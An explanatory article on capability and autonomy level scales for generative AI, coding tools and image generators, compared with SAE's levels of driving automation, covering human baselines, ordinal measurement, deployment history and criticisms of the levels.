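# Capability Levels for Generative AI and the Pace of Progress Between Them

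## What a scale of AI levels measures

A level scale for artificial intelligence is an ordered set of named stages, each with a condition that a system must meet to reach it. Since 2020, researchers, companies and governments have proposed such scales for generative AI, many of them based on the car industry's six levels of driving automation. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper on levels of artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks). They say the driving levels allowed clear discussion of policy and progress, and that AI would benefit from the same.

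For any scale of AI levels, we can ask what each level requires and how fast systems have moved from one level to the next. People often quote a level without naming its scale, which makes both questions impossible to answer.

### From generative models to agents

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or code after its developers have trained it on many existing examples. A language model is a generative model for text, including computer code. It extends a passage piece by piece, picking a likely continuation each time. Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained to work through intermediate steps before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, finds that they improved most visibly in mathematics, coding and science. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools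 to reach a goal. A coding agent might open a file, change it, run the program, read the error message and start again. The same review found agents increasingly capable and reliable in early 2026, though still prone to basic errors that limited their use in many settings. These categories overlap, since the same language model can answer questions in a chat window and drive an agent.

### Four things a level can rank

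Suppose a software firm has a language model that can write a complete, working program from a one-page description, but the firm only lets it suggest the next few lines of code, and programmers accept or reject each suggestion. What level is this model at?

One could rank the system by its performance, or the quality of its output, judged by whether its programs run and how they compare with those human programmers write. The firm's restriction doesn't affect this ranking, which depends on capability, meaning what a system can do when tested, whether or not anyone allows it to do so or uses it for that purpose. Morris and colleagues want levels of AGI to rest on capability because legal, ethical and social obstacles can keep a system out of use without making it less able.

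A scale could also rank generality, which Morris and colleagues define as the range of tasks on which a system reaches some target level of performance. This range can't be measured until someone sets the target. If the firm's model writes passable programs in twenty programming languages and excellent ones in three, its range is twenty languages or three, depending on whether the target is passable or excellent. The model may also be useless at drafting contracts, which matters a great deal on a scale of general ability but not at all on a scale for coding tools.

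Autonomy is how much of a task a system carries out without a person directing or checking it. The model ranks low on autonomy because of a decision by the firm. Morris and colleagues have a separate scale for this, on which programming with the help of a code-generating model falls under "AI as a Consultant", the second of five steps above using no AI. At that step the system plays a substantive part, but only when a person calls on it. In their account, greater capability makes the higher steps possible, but designers and users still choose the step. If the firm lifted its restriction, the model would move up the autonomy scale without any change to its parameters.

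None of these shows how dangerous a model is. A model that only answers questions has little autonomy, yet according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released new models with additional safeguards because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. The danger of the firm's model would depend on whether somebody could coax attack code out of it, a few suggested lines at a time. Danger also depends on the setting. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades an agent's power to affect its surroundings from 0 to 5 and links higher grades to higher risk. The grade reflects both how much the agent can change and the kind of environment it acts in. An agent with narrow powers in the physical world gets a 3, the same as one with sweeping control over a simulation.

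A system can score high on one of these measures and low on another. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give Waymo's self-driving car a 4 for autonomy and a 2 for generality, while ChatGPT-3.5, a 2022 chatbot, gets a 2 for autonomy and a 3 for generality. To say which is more advanced overall, one would have to decide how many steps of autonomy one step of generality is worth, and neither scale specifies this.

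### Benchmarks, baselines and harnesses

Placing a system on a scale usually starts with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A raw score of 60 out of 100 means little by itself, so many scales compare it with a human baseline, the results of a comparison group of people. They often express the comparison as a percentile. A system at the 70th percentile scored higher than 70% of the people in the group.

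The choice of comparison group can decide a model's level, as an invented example shows. Suppose level 1 covers everything below the 50th percentile, level 2 begins at the 50th, and level 3 begins at the 90th. The firm's model solves 60 of the 100 programming tasks in a benchmark. A hundred adults take the same test. Ninety have never programmed, and none of them solves more than ten tasks. The other ten can program. Four are hobbyists, who solve 35, 42, 50 and 58 tasks, and six are professionals, who solve 55, 66, 71, 78, 85 and 93.

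| Human baseline | People the model outscores | Percentile | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 95 of 100 | 95th | 3 |
| Adults who can program | 5 of 10 | 50th | 2 |
| Professional programmers | 1 of 6 | 17th | 1 |

The model solved 60 tasks in every row of the table. If the baseline were all adults, almost any working system would rank near the top in a skill that few people have, so that baseline is a poor choice for programming. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only adults who have the relevant skill. For example, they would compare a system's English writing only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This rule doesn't settle how much skill a person needs to be counted, and in the table, narrowing the baseline from people who can program to people who program for a living lowers the model's rating by one level.

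Something similar happened with GPT-4. In March 2023 its developer, OpenAI, announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the American licensing test for lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (Martínez, 2024) accepted the reported score of 298 but changed the comparison group. The score is near the 90th percentile on charts from a February sitting in Illinois, but most people who sit the exam in February are repeating it after failing in July. On a July chart, the same score is at about the 68th percentile, and among first-time takers it is at about the 62nd. Among those who passed, the closest group in the data to practising lawyers, it is at about the 48th percentile according to the paper's abstract and about the 45th according to its results section. On the invented scale above, GPT-4 would have been at level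 3, level 2 or level 1, depending on the comparison group.

The figures for first-time takers and for those who passed are estimates. The body that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, so Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve and worked out its spread from the average score and the pass rate in New York. The order of the results is more certain than their exact values, because removing people who failed can only make the comparison group stronger. The gap is wider on the essay half of the exam, where the percentile falls from about the 69th on the February chart to about the 15th among those who passed.

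A reader can check such a claim only if the developer describes the baseline. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations in the documents that accompany new models, developers should report the number of people, their qualifications and how the testers recruited them. With only six professionals, one person's bad day can move the model by 17 percentile points. Developers should also report the conditions of the human test and any important differences from the model's test. On the bar exam, for example, people work without books, whereas Martínez considers GPT-4 to have taken it "open-book" in effect because it had absorbed so much text in training.

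Morris and colleagues leave open which tools the people in the baseline should have, and suggest that it may depend on the task. Their example is the safety of a self-driving car, where a comparison with a person driving without any modern safety aids would not be the most informative, because the realistic alternative includes some of those aids. By the same reasoning, a coding model should perhaps be compared with programmers who have their usual search engine and editor.

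The model's score also depends on its harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test or in use. Suppose the firm's model scored its 60 in a harness that let it write each program once, without running it. A second harness lets it run the program, read the errors and try again, and it solves 75 tasks. It then outscores three of the six professionals instead of one, which puts it at the 50th percentile and at level 2 even against the strictest baseline. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make the same point about agents built on the same underlying model, whose grades may differ hugely depending on their tools and the environment they work in. Instructions also affect the score. Martínez found that GPT-4 did significantly better on the multiple-choice part of the bar exam when the prompt contained worked examples with their reasoning than when it contained only the question.

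### Why levels have no fixed distances

Level 3 is above level 2, but the numbers don't show how far above. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), the classic treatment, classifies scales by what they can tell us about the things on them. An ordinal scale shows only which of two things ranks higher. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences in number also represent equal differences in the quantity measured. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero as well, so we can say that one length is double another.

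His standard example of an ordinal scale is the hardness of minerals, which geologists rank from 1 to 10 by testing which mineral scratches which. Topaz is at 8, corundum at 9 and diamond at 10. The scratch test can't show how large the steps between them are, but an instrument that measures hardness directly gives values of roughly 200, 400 and 1,500, so the step from corundum to diamond is more than five times as large as the step from topaz to corundum.

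Scales of AI levels are ordinal unless their designers have done extra work to make them something more. According to Stevens, an ordinal scale can be renumbered in any way that preserves the order without losing information. Ranking models by their average level can therefore give different results depending on the numbering. Suppose model A is at level 4 in coding and level 1 in mathematics, while model B is at level 2 in both. A averages 2.5 and B averages 2, so A seems to be ahead. If levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 are renumbered as 1, 5, 6 and 7, which keeps the order, A averages 4 and B averages 5, so B seems to be ahead even though neither model has changed. Stevens did not want to ban such averages, since they are often useful in practice, but he warned that they are in error to the extent that the steps between levels are unequal.

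Percentiles do not fix the problem. Suppose successive levels begin at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles. A system overtakes 40 of every 100 people between the first two thresholds and 9 between the next two. If skill follows a bell curve, these steps are about 1.3 and 1.0 standard deviations. The second step is therefore about a quarter of the first when measured in people, but about four fifths of it when measured in skill. A further level that requires beating everyone has no fixed threshold, since it depends on who the best person in the sample is.

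"One level a year" is therefore not a speed. A year is a valid unit because time is measured on a ratio scale, but a level is not a unit of anything. If systems reached level 3 twelve months after level 2, and level 4 six months after that, the second wait was half as long as the first. That does not necessarily mean the pace of progress doubled, because the second step may have been smaller.

The speed of progress between levels can be calculated only if the levels correspond to a measured quantity. One candidate is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. In a hypothetical scale, level 2 stands for tasks of 10 minutes, level 3 for tasks of one hour and level 4 for tasks of eight hours. Models take twelve months to get from level 2 to level 3, and six months to get from level 3 to level 4. For steady exponential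 growth, the doubling time is the number of months divided by the base-2 logarithm of the growth factor. The first step is a sixfold rise, so task length doubled every 4.6 months. The second is an eightfold rise, so task length doubled every two months, and progress sped up sharply. If level 4 stood for tasks of 75 minutes instead, with the same dates, the second step would be a 25% rise with a doubling time of nearly 19 months, and progress would have slowed sharply. The statement "level 3 took a year and level 4 took six months" is true in both cases, so readers can't tell from it whether progress sped up or slowed down.

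Morris and colleagues suggest that the rate of progress between their levels may be nonlinear, and that a system that acquires the ability to learn new skills may reach the next level sooner. They give no measurements for this.

On an autonomy scale, the date a model reaches a level can reflect a decision about how to use it as well as an advance in technology. If a firm starts letting its model write whole programs unsupervised, the model rises several levels at once, even though it could already have written the same programs.

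## The levels of driving automation

The driving levels come from SAE International, an association of engineers in the car, truck and aircraft industries. Its document J3016 sorts automation in road vehicles into six levels, from 0, where a person does all the driving, to 5, where the vehicle can drive anywhere a person reasonably could. The first edition came out in January 2014 and the latest in September 2026.

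### Who does each part of the driving

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, April 2021 edition) defines the levels by dividing up the work of driving. This work, called the "dynamic driving task", consists of steering, accelerating and braking, watching for hazards and responding to them, planning manoeuvres such as overtaking, and signalling. It does not include choosing a destination or deciding when to leave.

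J3016 treats fallback separately from driving in normal conditions, because a system that does the latter well may be unable to handle a failure. If a radar sensor fails at speed, for example, a person or the system must either keep driving or bring the car to a stable stop.

The last element is the operational design domain, the conditions in which a feature is meant to work. These can include road type, weather, light, speed and location. One feature's domain might be slow, dense traffic on a motorway, and another's might be a mapped city centre.

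A system's level is the number of yes answers to five questions. Does it continuously handle either steering or speed? Does it handle both at once? Does it also monitor the road and respond? Does it also perform the fallback? Can it do all this without a restricted domain?

| Level and 2021 name | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
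| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | Person who stands ready | Limited |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

A car whose only automation is emergency braking is level 0, because the system steps in for a moment and then leaves the driving to the person. Cruise control that keeps a set distance from the car ahead is level 1. Combined with a feature that keeps the car in the middle of its lane, it is level 2. A system that does all the driving in motorway traffic jams, but needs a person to take over when the traffic clears, is level 3. A driverless shuttle on a university campus is level 4.

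A level 5 car only has to cope with the roads and weather that a typically skilled driver could manage, so it may pull over and wait in a white-out snowstorm. A car that can drive on every road in the United States could still be level 5 if the law were the only thing stopping it from crossing into Canada.

The levels apply to features, and one car can have features at several levels. A driver might use a level 1 feature on a country road, a level 2 feature on the motorway and a level 4 feature that parks the car after everyone has got out. "A level 3 car" is shorthand for a car with a level 3 feature, and when the driver switches that feature off, the car operates at a lower level.

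### The same motorway at level 2 and level 3

Suppose a car has two motorway features, one at level 2 and one at level 3, and the level 3 feature works only in dense traffic. When traffic has slowed to 40 km/h, the car stays in its lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead with either feature on, so someone watching from a bridge couldn't tell which one was in use.

With the level 2 feature on, the driver still has to watch the road. In a one-page chart for the public, SAE International (2021) instructs drivers to "constantly supervise" such features and to steer or brake as needed. The car may not recognise a tyre lying in the lane, so the driver has to see it and react. She may take her hands off the wheel if the carmaker allows it, but she can't read her messages. Under J3016, she remains the driver even while she neglects these duties.

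With the level 3 feature on, the car has to detect the tyre. She can look away and read if local law allows it, since SAE International describes its roles as technical, not legal. She can't go to sleep, because she has to take over when the car alerts her. When the traffic clears and the feature is about to leave its domain, it alerts her and keeps driving for at least several seconds while she puts down her book and takes the wheel. She also has to respond to an obvious fault, such as broken suspension, even without an alert. If she does nothing, some cars will stop in their lane and switch on the hazard lights, but J3016 doesn't require this at level 3.

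A level 4 motorway feature would let her sleep. It might prompt her to drive as the exit approached, and if she didn't wake up, the car would bring itself to a safe stop.

J3016 calls levels 1 and 2 "driver support" and levels 3 to 5 "automated driving". *Driving Automation Definitions*, a guide on the website of the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, counts anyone who is expected to pay attention as still driving. The break between levels 2 and 3 matters most to the person in the driver's seat, because level 3 relieves her of the driving itself until she has to take over again, while the step from level 1 to level 2 relieves her only of a physical chore.

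It matters to the carmaker too. In *Η κούρσα για την αυτόνομη οδήγηση στρέφεται στα συστήματα Επιπέδου 2*, an article on the Greek business site Newmoney, a consultant at PwC's Strategy& says that level 3 needs far more testing because responsibility for the driving passes from the driver to the manufacturer. A taxi company has more to gain from the step to level 4, because at level 3 it would still have to pay somebody, in the car or at a remote desk, to stand ready to take over.

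### How a feature gets its level

The manufacturer assigns the level. According to SAE International, no set of tests can conclusively establish it, because the level reflects what the designers intend the feature and the person to do. A level 5 feature that meets a road it can't handle doesn't automatically drop to level 4. A prototype that its engineers intend to be level 4 is already level 4, even if a test driver sits at the wheel ready to take over. The scope of the September 2026 edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* also bases the levels on the expected roles of the driver and the system, not on what either actually does.

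A company can therefore truthfully announce a level 4 test car years before the car can drive without a test driver. The announcement date shows when engineers began working towards level 4. Finding out when the technology worked requires the date of the first trips without a driver.

J3016 also does not imply that level 4 is better or more sophisticated than level 3, and it sets no order in which manufacturers must introduce the levels. The 2021 edition calls the levels "nominal, rather than ordinal". In Stevens's classification, a nominal scale uses numbers only as labels, like the numbers on football shirts.

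Driverless airport shuttles on fenced tracks have been level 4 for decades, yet they are much easier to build than a level 3 feature that has to deal with mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads. J3016 uses one number to cover both who does the driving and under what conditions (the domain). The committee acknowledges that it did this for simplicity, and says that an accurate description of a feature at levels 1 to 4 needs both the level and the domain.

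A system at each J3016 level does everything required at the level below and something more, so the levels rank systems by how much of the driving they take on. In that narrow sense J3016 is an ordinal scale of autonomy, though the committee does not call it one.

The committee also rules out levels such as 2.5. Barbara Wendling, who chaired it, told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), SAE's magazine, "There are no in-betweens!" But carmakers now sell what Newmoney calls "Level 2 Plus-Plus", which changes lanes by itself and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The driver must still supervise it, so it is level 2 under J3016.

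### Five editions

SAE International took most of its scheme from the German Federal Highway Research Institute and added a sixth level, full automation, at the top. The first edition of J3016 (2014) gave complete definitions only for the three highest levels and described the lower ones as points of reference. The September 2016 revision (SAE International, 2016) clarified how levels 0 to 2 differ and which technologies the scheme covers. SAE revised the standard again in June 2018.

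The April 2021 edition was a joint project with the International Organization for Standardization. According to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), its main changes clarified the line between levels 3 and 4 and added terms for people who support a vehicle remotely. The September 2026 edition has new short descriptions of the levels, which the committee wrote to make the differences easier to understand. It replaces "Conditional driving automation", for example, with a statement that the car drives under defined conditions and that a person must drive after an alert or an evident malfunction. The committee notes that these descriptions are not the definitions.

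### Level 4 reached the public before level 3

In July 2017 Audi presented an A8 saloon with a traffic-jam feature that it described as the first level 3 system in a production car. Audi never activated the feature for customers, and abandoned it in 2020. Honda was the first to supply customers with a working level 3 system, leasing 100 Legend saloons in Japan from March 2021. The system worked in congestion on expressways at up to 50 km/h. Mercedes-Benz began selling a similar feature in Germany in May 2022, with a limit of 60 km/h, and BMW followed in 2024.

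People could already ride in a level 4 taxi five months before Honda's first leases. In October 2020 Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened its service in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, to the general public with nobody in the driver's seat. Baidu received permits for paid driverless rides in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022. By the end of 2025, Waymo was operating in parts of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

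Newmoney reports that Mercedes-Benz and BMW have since temporarily suspended development of level 3, citing cost and limited demand, and that Stellantis has postponed its first level 3 system. Advanced level 2 features give customers much of the same benefit at a fraction of the cost, and the driver remains legally responsible. An executive at the consultancy Capgemini told the site that level 3 was only postponed and that the end of the decade was a realistic date for its return.

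The Chinese carmakers Changan and BAIC have level 3 systems in use under special conditional permits. In September 2026 China published the final text of its first mandatory safety standard for levels 3 and 4, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026). The standard takes effect on 1 July 2027. Level 2 already has a penetration rate of 70.5% in passenger vehicles there, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*.

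Regulators elsewhere are also catching up. China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reported in June that the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems had been formally approved. According to Newmoney, new United Nations rules will allow manufacturers to sell level 3 and level 4 cars in the European Union, Australia, Japan and South Korea from 2027.

US officials are now dealing with problems caused by driverless cars in daily service. In July 2026, the federal road safety regulator wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles getting in the way of police and other first responders, according to The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). Some had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances. On 30 September, California's governor signed a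 law on remote operation and emergency response, and most of its requirements apply from July 2028.

### Forecasts and what happened

Carmakers expected all this to go faster. Three of their forecasts had dates attached.

| Company | Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | August 2016 | High-volume level 4 cars without steering wheels or pedals, working in a ride service in 2021 | No such service in 2021; Argo AI, the developer Ford backed, closed in October 2022 |
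| General Motors | November 2017 | Robotaxis at scale in dense cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise first charged for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022; GM stopped funding the service in December 2024 |
| Tesla | April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | First rides in June 2025, in a small area of Austin, with an employee in each car |

GM was about three years late with its first paid driverless rides and never reached the scale it had forecast. Tesla was five years late and had only a tiny fraction of the fleet it had promised. Google succeeded first, but it also took longer than it expected. Its co-founder Sergey Brin said in September 2012 that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years, and it took eight. People remember forecasts like these because they failed, so we can't use them to estimate how late a typical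 forecast was.

Most of the shortfall was in the number of cars and where they drove, neither of which affects the level. Waymo's public service was at level 4 in October 2020 and remained there after expanding from one set of suburbs to five metropolitan areas, so its level did not reflect that progress.

The dates also show that the levels are not a timetable. Level 4 became available to the public before level 3, and two carmakers that had reached level 3 then stepped back from it for commercial reasons.

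### Criticisms of the levels

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have long doubted that people can do the job level 2 leaves them. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves operators to monitor a process where little happens, which people can't do well for more than about half an hour. Better automation can make this worse, since a driver who has seen the car handle every bend for a month has less reason to keep watching. At level 2, J3016 makes the driver responsible for watching but doesn't require the manufacturer to check that she does, so a feature that only meets the definition may well be unsafe.

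SAE International responds that J3016 classifies features and imposes no requirements on them. The 2026 edition states that it "is not a safety standard". That is a fair description of the document, but the committee also intends it to help with drafting laws and regulations, and lawmakers who use the levels must add safety requirements separately. China has done so in a new standard. According to Global Times, it requires a level 3 or 4 system to drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive person.

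The concern at level 3 is the handover from the car to the person. Under J3016, the person gets "sufficient time" to respond and the car keeps driving for at least several seconds, but J3016 gives no exact number. An industry expert told The Autopian, a car news site, that there are no clear parameters for how long a successful handover should take or how it should happen. He said that if lane markings disappear, a car using only cameras can drive safely for about three more seconds, and other sensors can extend this to as much as 30.

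People may need much of that time. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a motorway simulator to resume driving when they felt ready. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and were generally slower when they had been busy with something else. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 60 metres in 2 seconds and nearly 800 metres in 26. The range shows how much people differ, but the drivers were under no time pressure, so the longest times don't show what they would do in an emergency.

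In 2019, Toshiyuki Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan criticised the definition of level 3, arguing that a design shouldn't depend on the driver always responding properly. They also examined ways for the system to act when the driver doesn't. Regulators have addressed part of this problem. UN Regulation 157, which Mercedes-Benz used for its German approval, requires a car to bring itself to a stop if the driver ignores the alert. Except in severe failures, the car must wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop.

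In *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020), the social scientists Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe argued that numbered levels encourage people to see progress as the gradual removal of humans, and draw attention away from the people and surroundings that automated vehicles still depend on. The committee's 2021 edition states that the levels are nominal, but it also refers to "lower" and "upper" levels, and lists among SAE's improvements to the German scheme distinctions that allow "a step-wise progression through the levels". This wording gives readers some reason to see the levels as ordered steps. The 2026 edition may help, since it replaces words like "partial", "high" and "full" with descriptions of what the person has to do.

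Wendling's defence of J3016 in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering was modest. She called it a convention that could have been different but is at least comprehensive and coherent, and added that without it people would lack the language to argue about it. This is a good argument for having shared definitions of who is driving, but it doesn't support using the level numbers to measure progress.

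## Scales for generated text, code and images

Readers usually can't tell from a finished text whether a person wrote it, a program wrote it, or a person picked it from several versions a program produced. Edwards, Perrone and Doyle (2020), in *Transparency in Language Generation*, adapted the levels of driving automation to describe these differences. By 2023 the software company Sourcegraph had done the same for code, and in 2026 researchers published five levels for generated images.

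### Who wrote the words

Edwards and colleagues worried that advertising, media reports and vague descriptions could mislead people about how much of a text a machine had produced. They cited research showing that people choose words and judge trustworthiness differently depending on whether they think they are talking to a person or a computer. People who don't know which it is may also expect too much of the system, and some stop using it when it falls short. The three researchers liked the driving levels because carmakers, journalists, lawmakers and buyers could all use them to describe who was in control.

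The six levels distinguish two jobs, writing the language and selecting what to use. At level 0 a person does both, perhaps with a spell checker. At level 1 a person has still written everything, but a program presents it. In a telephone menu, for example, every branch leads to lines that somebody wrote in advance.

New text first appears at level 2, where a person and a program share the work. The makers of many Twitter bots, for example, wrote templates and lists of words to fill the gaps, and the program combined them. A program can also suggest words for a person to choose from. Voicebox, a predictive keyboard, learns from a novel or a set of song lyrics and lets its user build a new text one word at a time.

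At level 3, the program writes and the person mainly selects. The example is The Economist's 2019 interview with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The journalist Tom Standage typed in questions, received several answers and chose which ones to print. Edwards and colleagues objected that the article obscured Standage's part in composing the interview and so suggested more automation than there had been.

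A Level 4 system works without human supervision, but only in one domain. An example is the text adventure game AI Dungeon, in which a version of GPT-2 trained on role-playing texts continued the story from whatever the player typed. Level 5 removes the restriction to one domain, so the same system must handle both practical transactions and open-ended social conversation without modification. No system could do this in 2020.

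GPT-2 is therefore at level 3 in The Economist and at level 4 in AI Dungeon. The level describes how a particular text was produced, which is what Edwards and colleagues wanted readers to know. They also warned that a higher level does not necessarily mean better or more useful output. Standage's choices presumably improved the interview, but they also place it below the game.

The line between levels 2 and 3 is unclear, because text that a program generates and a person selects can fall under either. The difference seems to be the size of the piece selected, since a Voicebox user picks single words while Standage picked whole answers, but the definitions don't say how large a piece has to be to count as level 3. Someone who asks a chatbot for a draft and rewrites half of it is probably at level 2, though it's hard to say how much rewriting it takes to move from level 3 to level 2.

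On a plain reading, chatbots have since met the conditions for level 5. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, could chat about a user's weekend and talk a customer through returning a purchase, but it couldn't process the return. Agents with tools can now process returns too. Their mistakes don't lower their level because the definition doesn't include quality.

Chatbots thus reached the top of this scale less than two and a half years after its publication, so it can't measure any progress since then. People can still use it to label texts. For example, in 2026 a columnist who chooses among a chatbot's drafts is publishing level 3 text, and a shop's chatbot that discusses only orders is at level 4, even if both use the same model.

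### Who checks the code

Sourcegraph, which sells a coding assistant called Cody, proposed the levels in *How we're thinking about the levels of code AI*. It used them to plan Cody's development and to explain to customers what such tools could do. An employee presented them at the AI Engineer Summit, an industry conference, in 2023.

| Level | What the AI does | Who checks the code | Stated driving counterpart |
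|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no AI assistance | Nothing | Developer | Level 0 |
| 1, code completion | Finishes a line or a function from the surrounding code | Developer, each completion | Level 1 |
| 2, code creation | Writes longer pieces or fixes existing code, in one operation | Developer, all of it | Level 2 |
| 3, supervised automation | Works towards a goal in several steps and tests its own work | Developer, the finished change | Level 3 |
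| 4, full automation | Does the same for more complex tasks | Nobody | Level 4 |
| 5, AI-led full autonomy | Sets its own goals | Not stated | None |

At level 1, a developer types the name of a sorting function and the assistant fills in the code. At level 3, she might ask for a new field in an application's user profiles. The AI finds the files to change, asks her what the field should contain, writes the code and tests, and submits them for review. Sourcegraph compares this to giving work to an intern or junior developer with unlimited time and patience. It compares level 4 to a chief executive trusting a senior engineer's work without reading it.

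A level 5 code AI would decide for itself what to build. This has no counterpart in driving, because a level 5 car still goes where its passenger tells it. Sourcegraph's nearest analogy is a transport company that keeps refining its business to be more useful to its customers.

The driving and coding scales also match only loosely at level 3. A person using a level 3 driving feature can read a book until she has to take over, while a developer at Sourcegraph's level 3 reviews every finished change. The developer can do this because a code change, unlike a lane change, can be held for approval before it takes effect.

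Level 4 requires both harder tasks and no human review, and a tool may meet only one of these conditions. For example, an AI that updates the copyright year on a website every January without anyone checking the change works without review, but its task is far too simple for level 4. In the driving levels, a feature's operational design domain is stated alongside its level to account for easy conditions. Sourcegraph's scale has no equivalent, and the company admits that it doesn't yet know how to specify which tasks are too complex for level 3.

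*Soei* (2026), a later proposal for coding agents, fills part of this gap by granting levels separately for each class of task. An agent must meet set standards on tests to earn a level, and loses it if its results get worse, for instance after a model upgrade. At the highest level, the agent can merge and release code within a policy set by people, who review the audit records.

Sourcegraph also requires tools to reach its levels in order, reasoning that an AI has to be good at completing code before it can write larger pieces. It recommends that customers use this order to check for exaggerated sales claims. The levels for driving automation have no such rule, and level 4 reached the public before level 3.

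Two scales can rate the same product differently even when both use the same driving comparison. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025), an academic proposal, puts GitHub Copilot at level 2 because it can turn a description of a function into a complete block of code. Sourcegraph mentions Copilot under level 1, and its example for that level is also a complete function. A claim that coding tools moved from level 1 to level 2 between 2023 and 2025 could therefore result from switching scales.

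The evidence for 2026 fits Sourcegraph's level 3. *The Role Specialization Model (RSM)* (August 2026) cites an analysis of coding agents' contributions to real projects. The agents could read existing code and plan, write and submit changes, while developers moved towards directing and reviewing the work.

*Empirical Insights from AI-Powered Software Engineering in Practice* (October 2026) reports that developers give agents more autonomy in prototyping and less as code nears production. Within a single task, autonomy is also higher while developers explore options than when they settle on one. One team can therefore use the same agent at level 4 for a throwaway prototype and at level 2 or 3 for the product it sells.

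The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to its capability level. Sourcegraph's chief technology officer, Beyang Liu, says agents write 90% of his code in *From Code Search to AI Agents* (2026), an interview page from the venture capital firm a16z. The figure covers only his own work, and he could reach it at level 2, 3 or 4, depending on how much of the code he reads.

Adoption figures have a similar weakness. Sourcegraph's article opens by claiming that the share of developers using code AI rose from under 1% to around 92% in a year. According to AI Engineer, the survey behind a similar headline covered 500 US developers at large employers and counted personal use as well as work use. That survey can't establish a worldwide figure or the starting point of under 1%. It also counts a developer who accepts one suggested line a week the same as one who hands over whole projects.

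### Why a realistic picture can come from a low-level system

Realism is only the starting point on the scale for images. In *Visual Generation in the New Era*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) set out to rank systems by the kind of competence they show, inspired by OpenAI's stages for general AI. Their levels differ in how much information the model can use in a single forward pass (here, one run from input to finished picture) and in whether a controller outside the image model organises several passes.

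At level 1, atomic generation, the model takes a text prompt and returns a plausible picture. The user cannot control the layout, so a request for a red cube to the left of a blue sphere may produce the cube on the right. Level 2, conditional generation, adds one explicit constraint, such as an outline, a depth map or a reference photograph. A typical failure at this level is that one object takes on another's properties. If the user marks one box for a red hat and another for a blue scarf, the scarf may come out red.

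At level 3, in-context generation, the model still produces its output in one pass, but it can use several references or a history of earlier edits. The hard part is changing only what the user asked to change. Repeated editing alone doesn't take a system beyond level 3, because each round is one pass over a longer input.

At level 4, agentic generation, making a picture is one step in a loop. The system has to choose its next action based on what it observes, use the results, work towards a goal over several passes and decide when to stop. Most current systems in this area follow a sequence their engineers fixed in advance, so they only partly qualify. JarvisArt comes closer because it chooses among more than 200 tools in the photo editor Lightroom according to the user's request and the current state of the picture.

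Level 5, world-modelling generation, requires pictures that show what would physically happen after an action. Wu and colleagues place this level in the future, but they count learned simulations of the games DOOM and Minecraft as early demonstrations. These simulations draw each new frame in response to the player's actions.

A level 1 model learns to produce pictures that look like its training images, and with enough good examples it can produce one that passes for a photograph. It doesn't need to count objects, work out how they connect, or remember what it drew earlier. Common automatic measures score realism and agreement with the prompt, so they mostly test levels 1 and 2. Votes between two anonymous pictures show which one people prefer, but voters may not notice when a popular model gets spelling or spatial relations wrong.

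To test the higher levels, Wu and colleagues gave Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 eight groups of tasks. One level 2 task asked for a metro map with 18 stations, four coloured lines and a central station where all four lines meet. GPT-Image-2 took more than 13 minutes to draw a professional-looking map. It had the right number of stations, but only three lines met in the centre, and the Yellow line branched in the wrong place. When the researchers gave the map and the prompt to GPT 5.5, a model that can analyse images, it found all the major errors in nine seconds.

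Another task tested memory across edits. The researchers started with a picture of a cat beside a table and told Nano Banana to double the cat's size, then add a mouse, then restore the cat to its original size. In the last picture, the cat had grown again and the mouse had disappeared. Wu and colleagues think the system was working only from the previous picture, in which the cat was already enlarged, so it had no record of the original size.

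Nano Banana did better on a level 4 task, a Chinese physics exam question that it had to solve on the page. It wrote its working in the empty space without covering the question, and its numerical results were consistent. On a level 5 task, it replaced a person with a robot in four frames from a kitchen camera. The robot looked the same throughout, but it wasn't pouring anything in the frame where the person had been pouring something into a pot.

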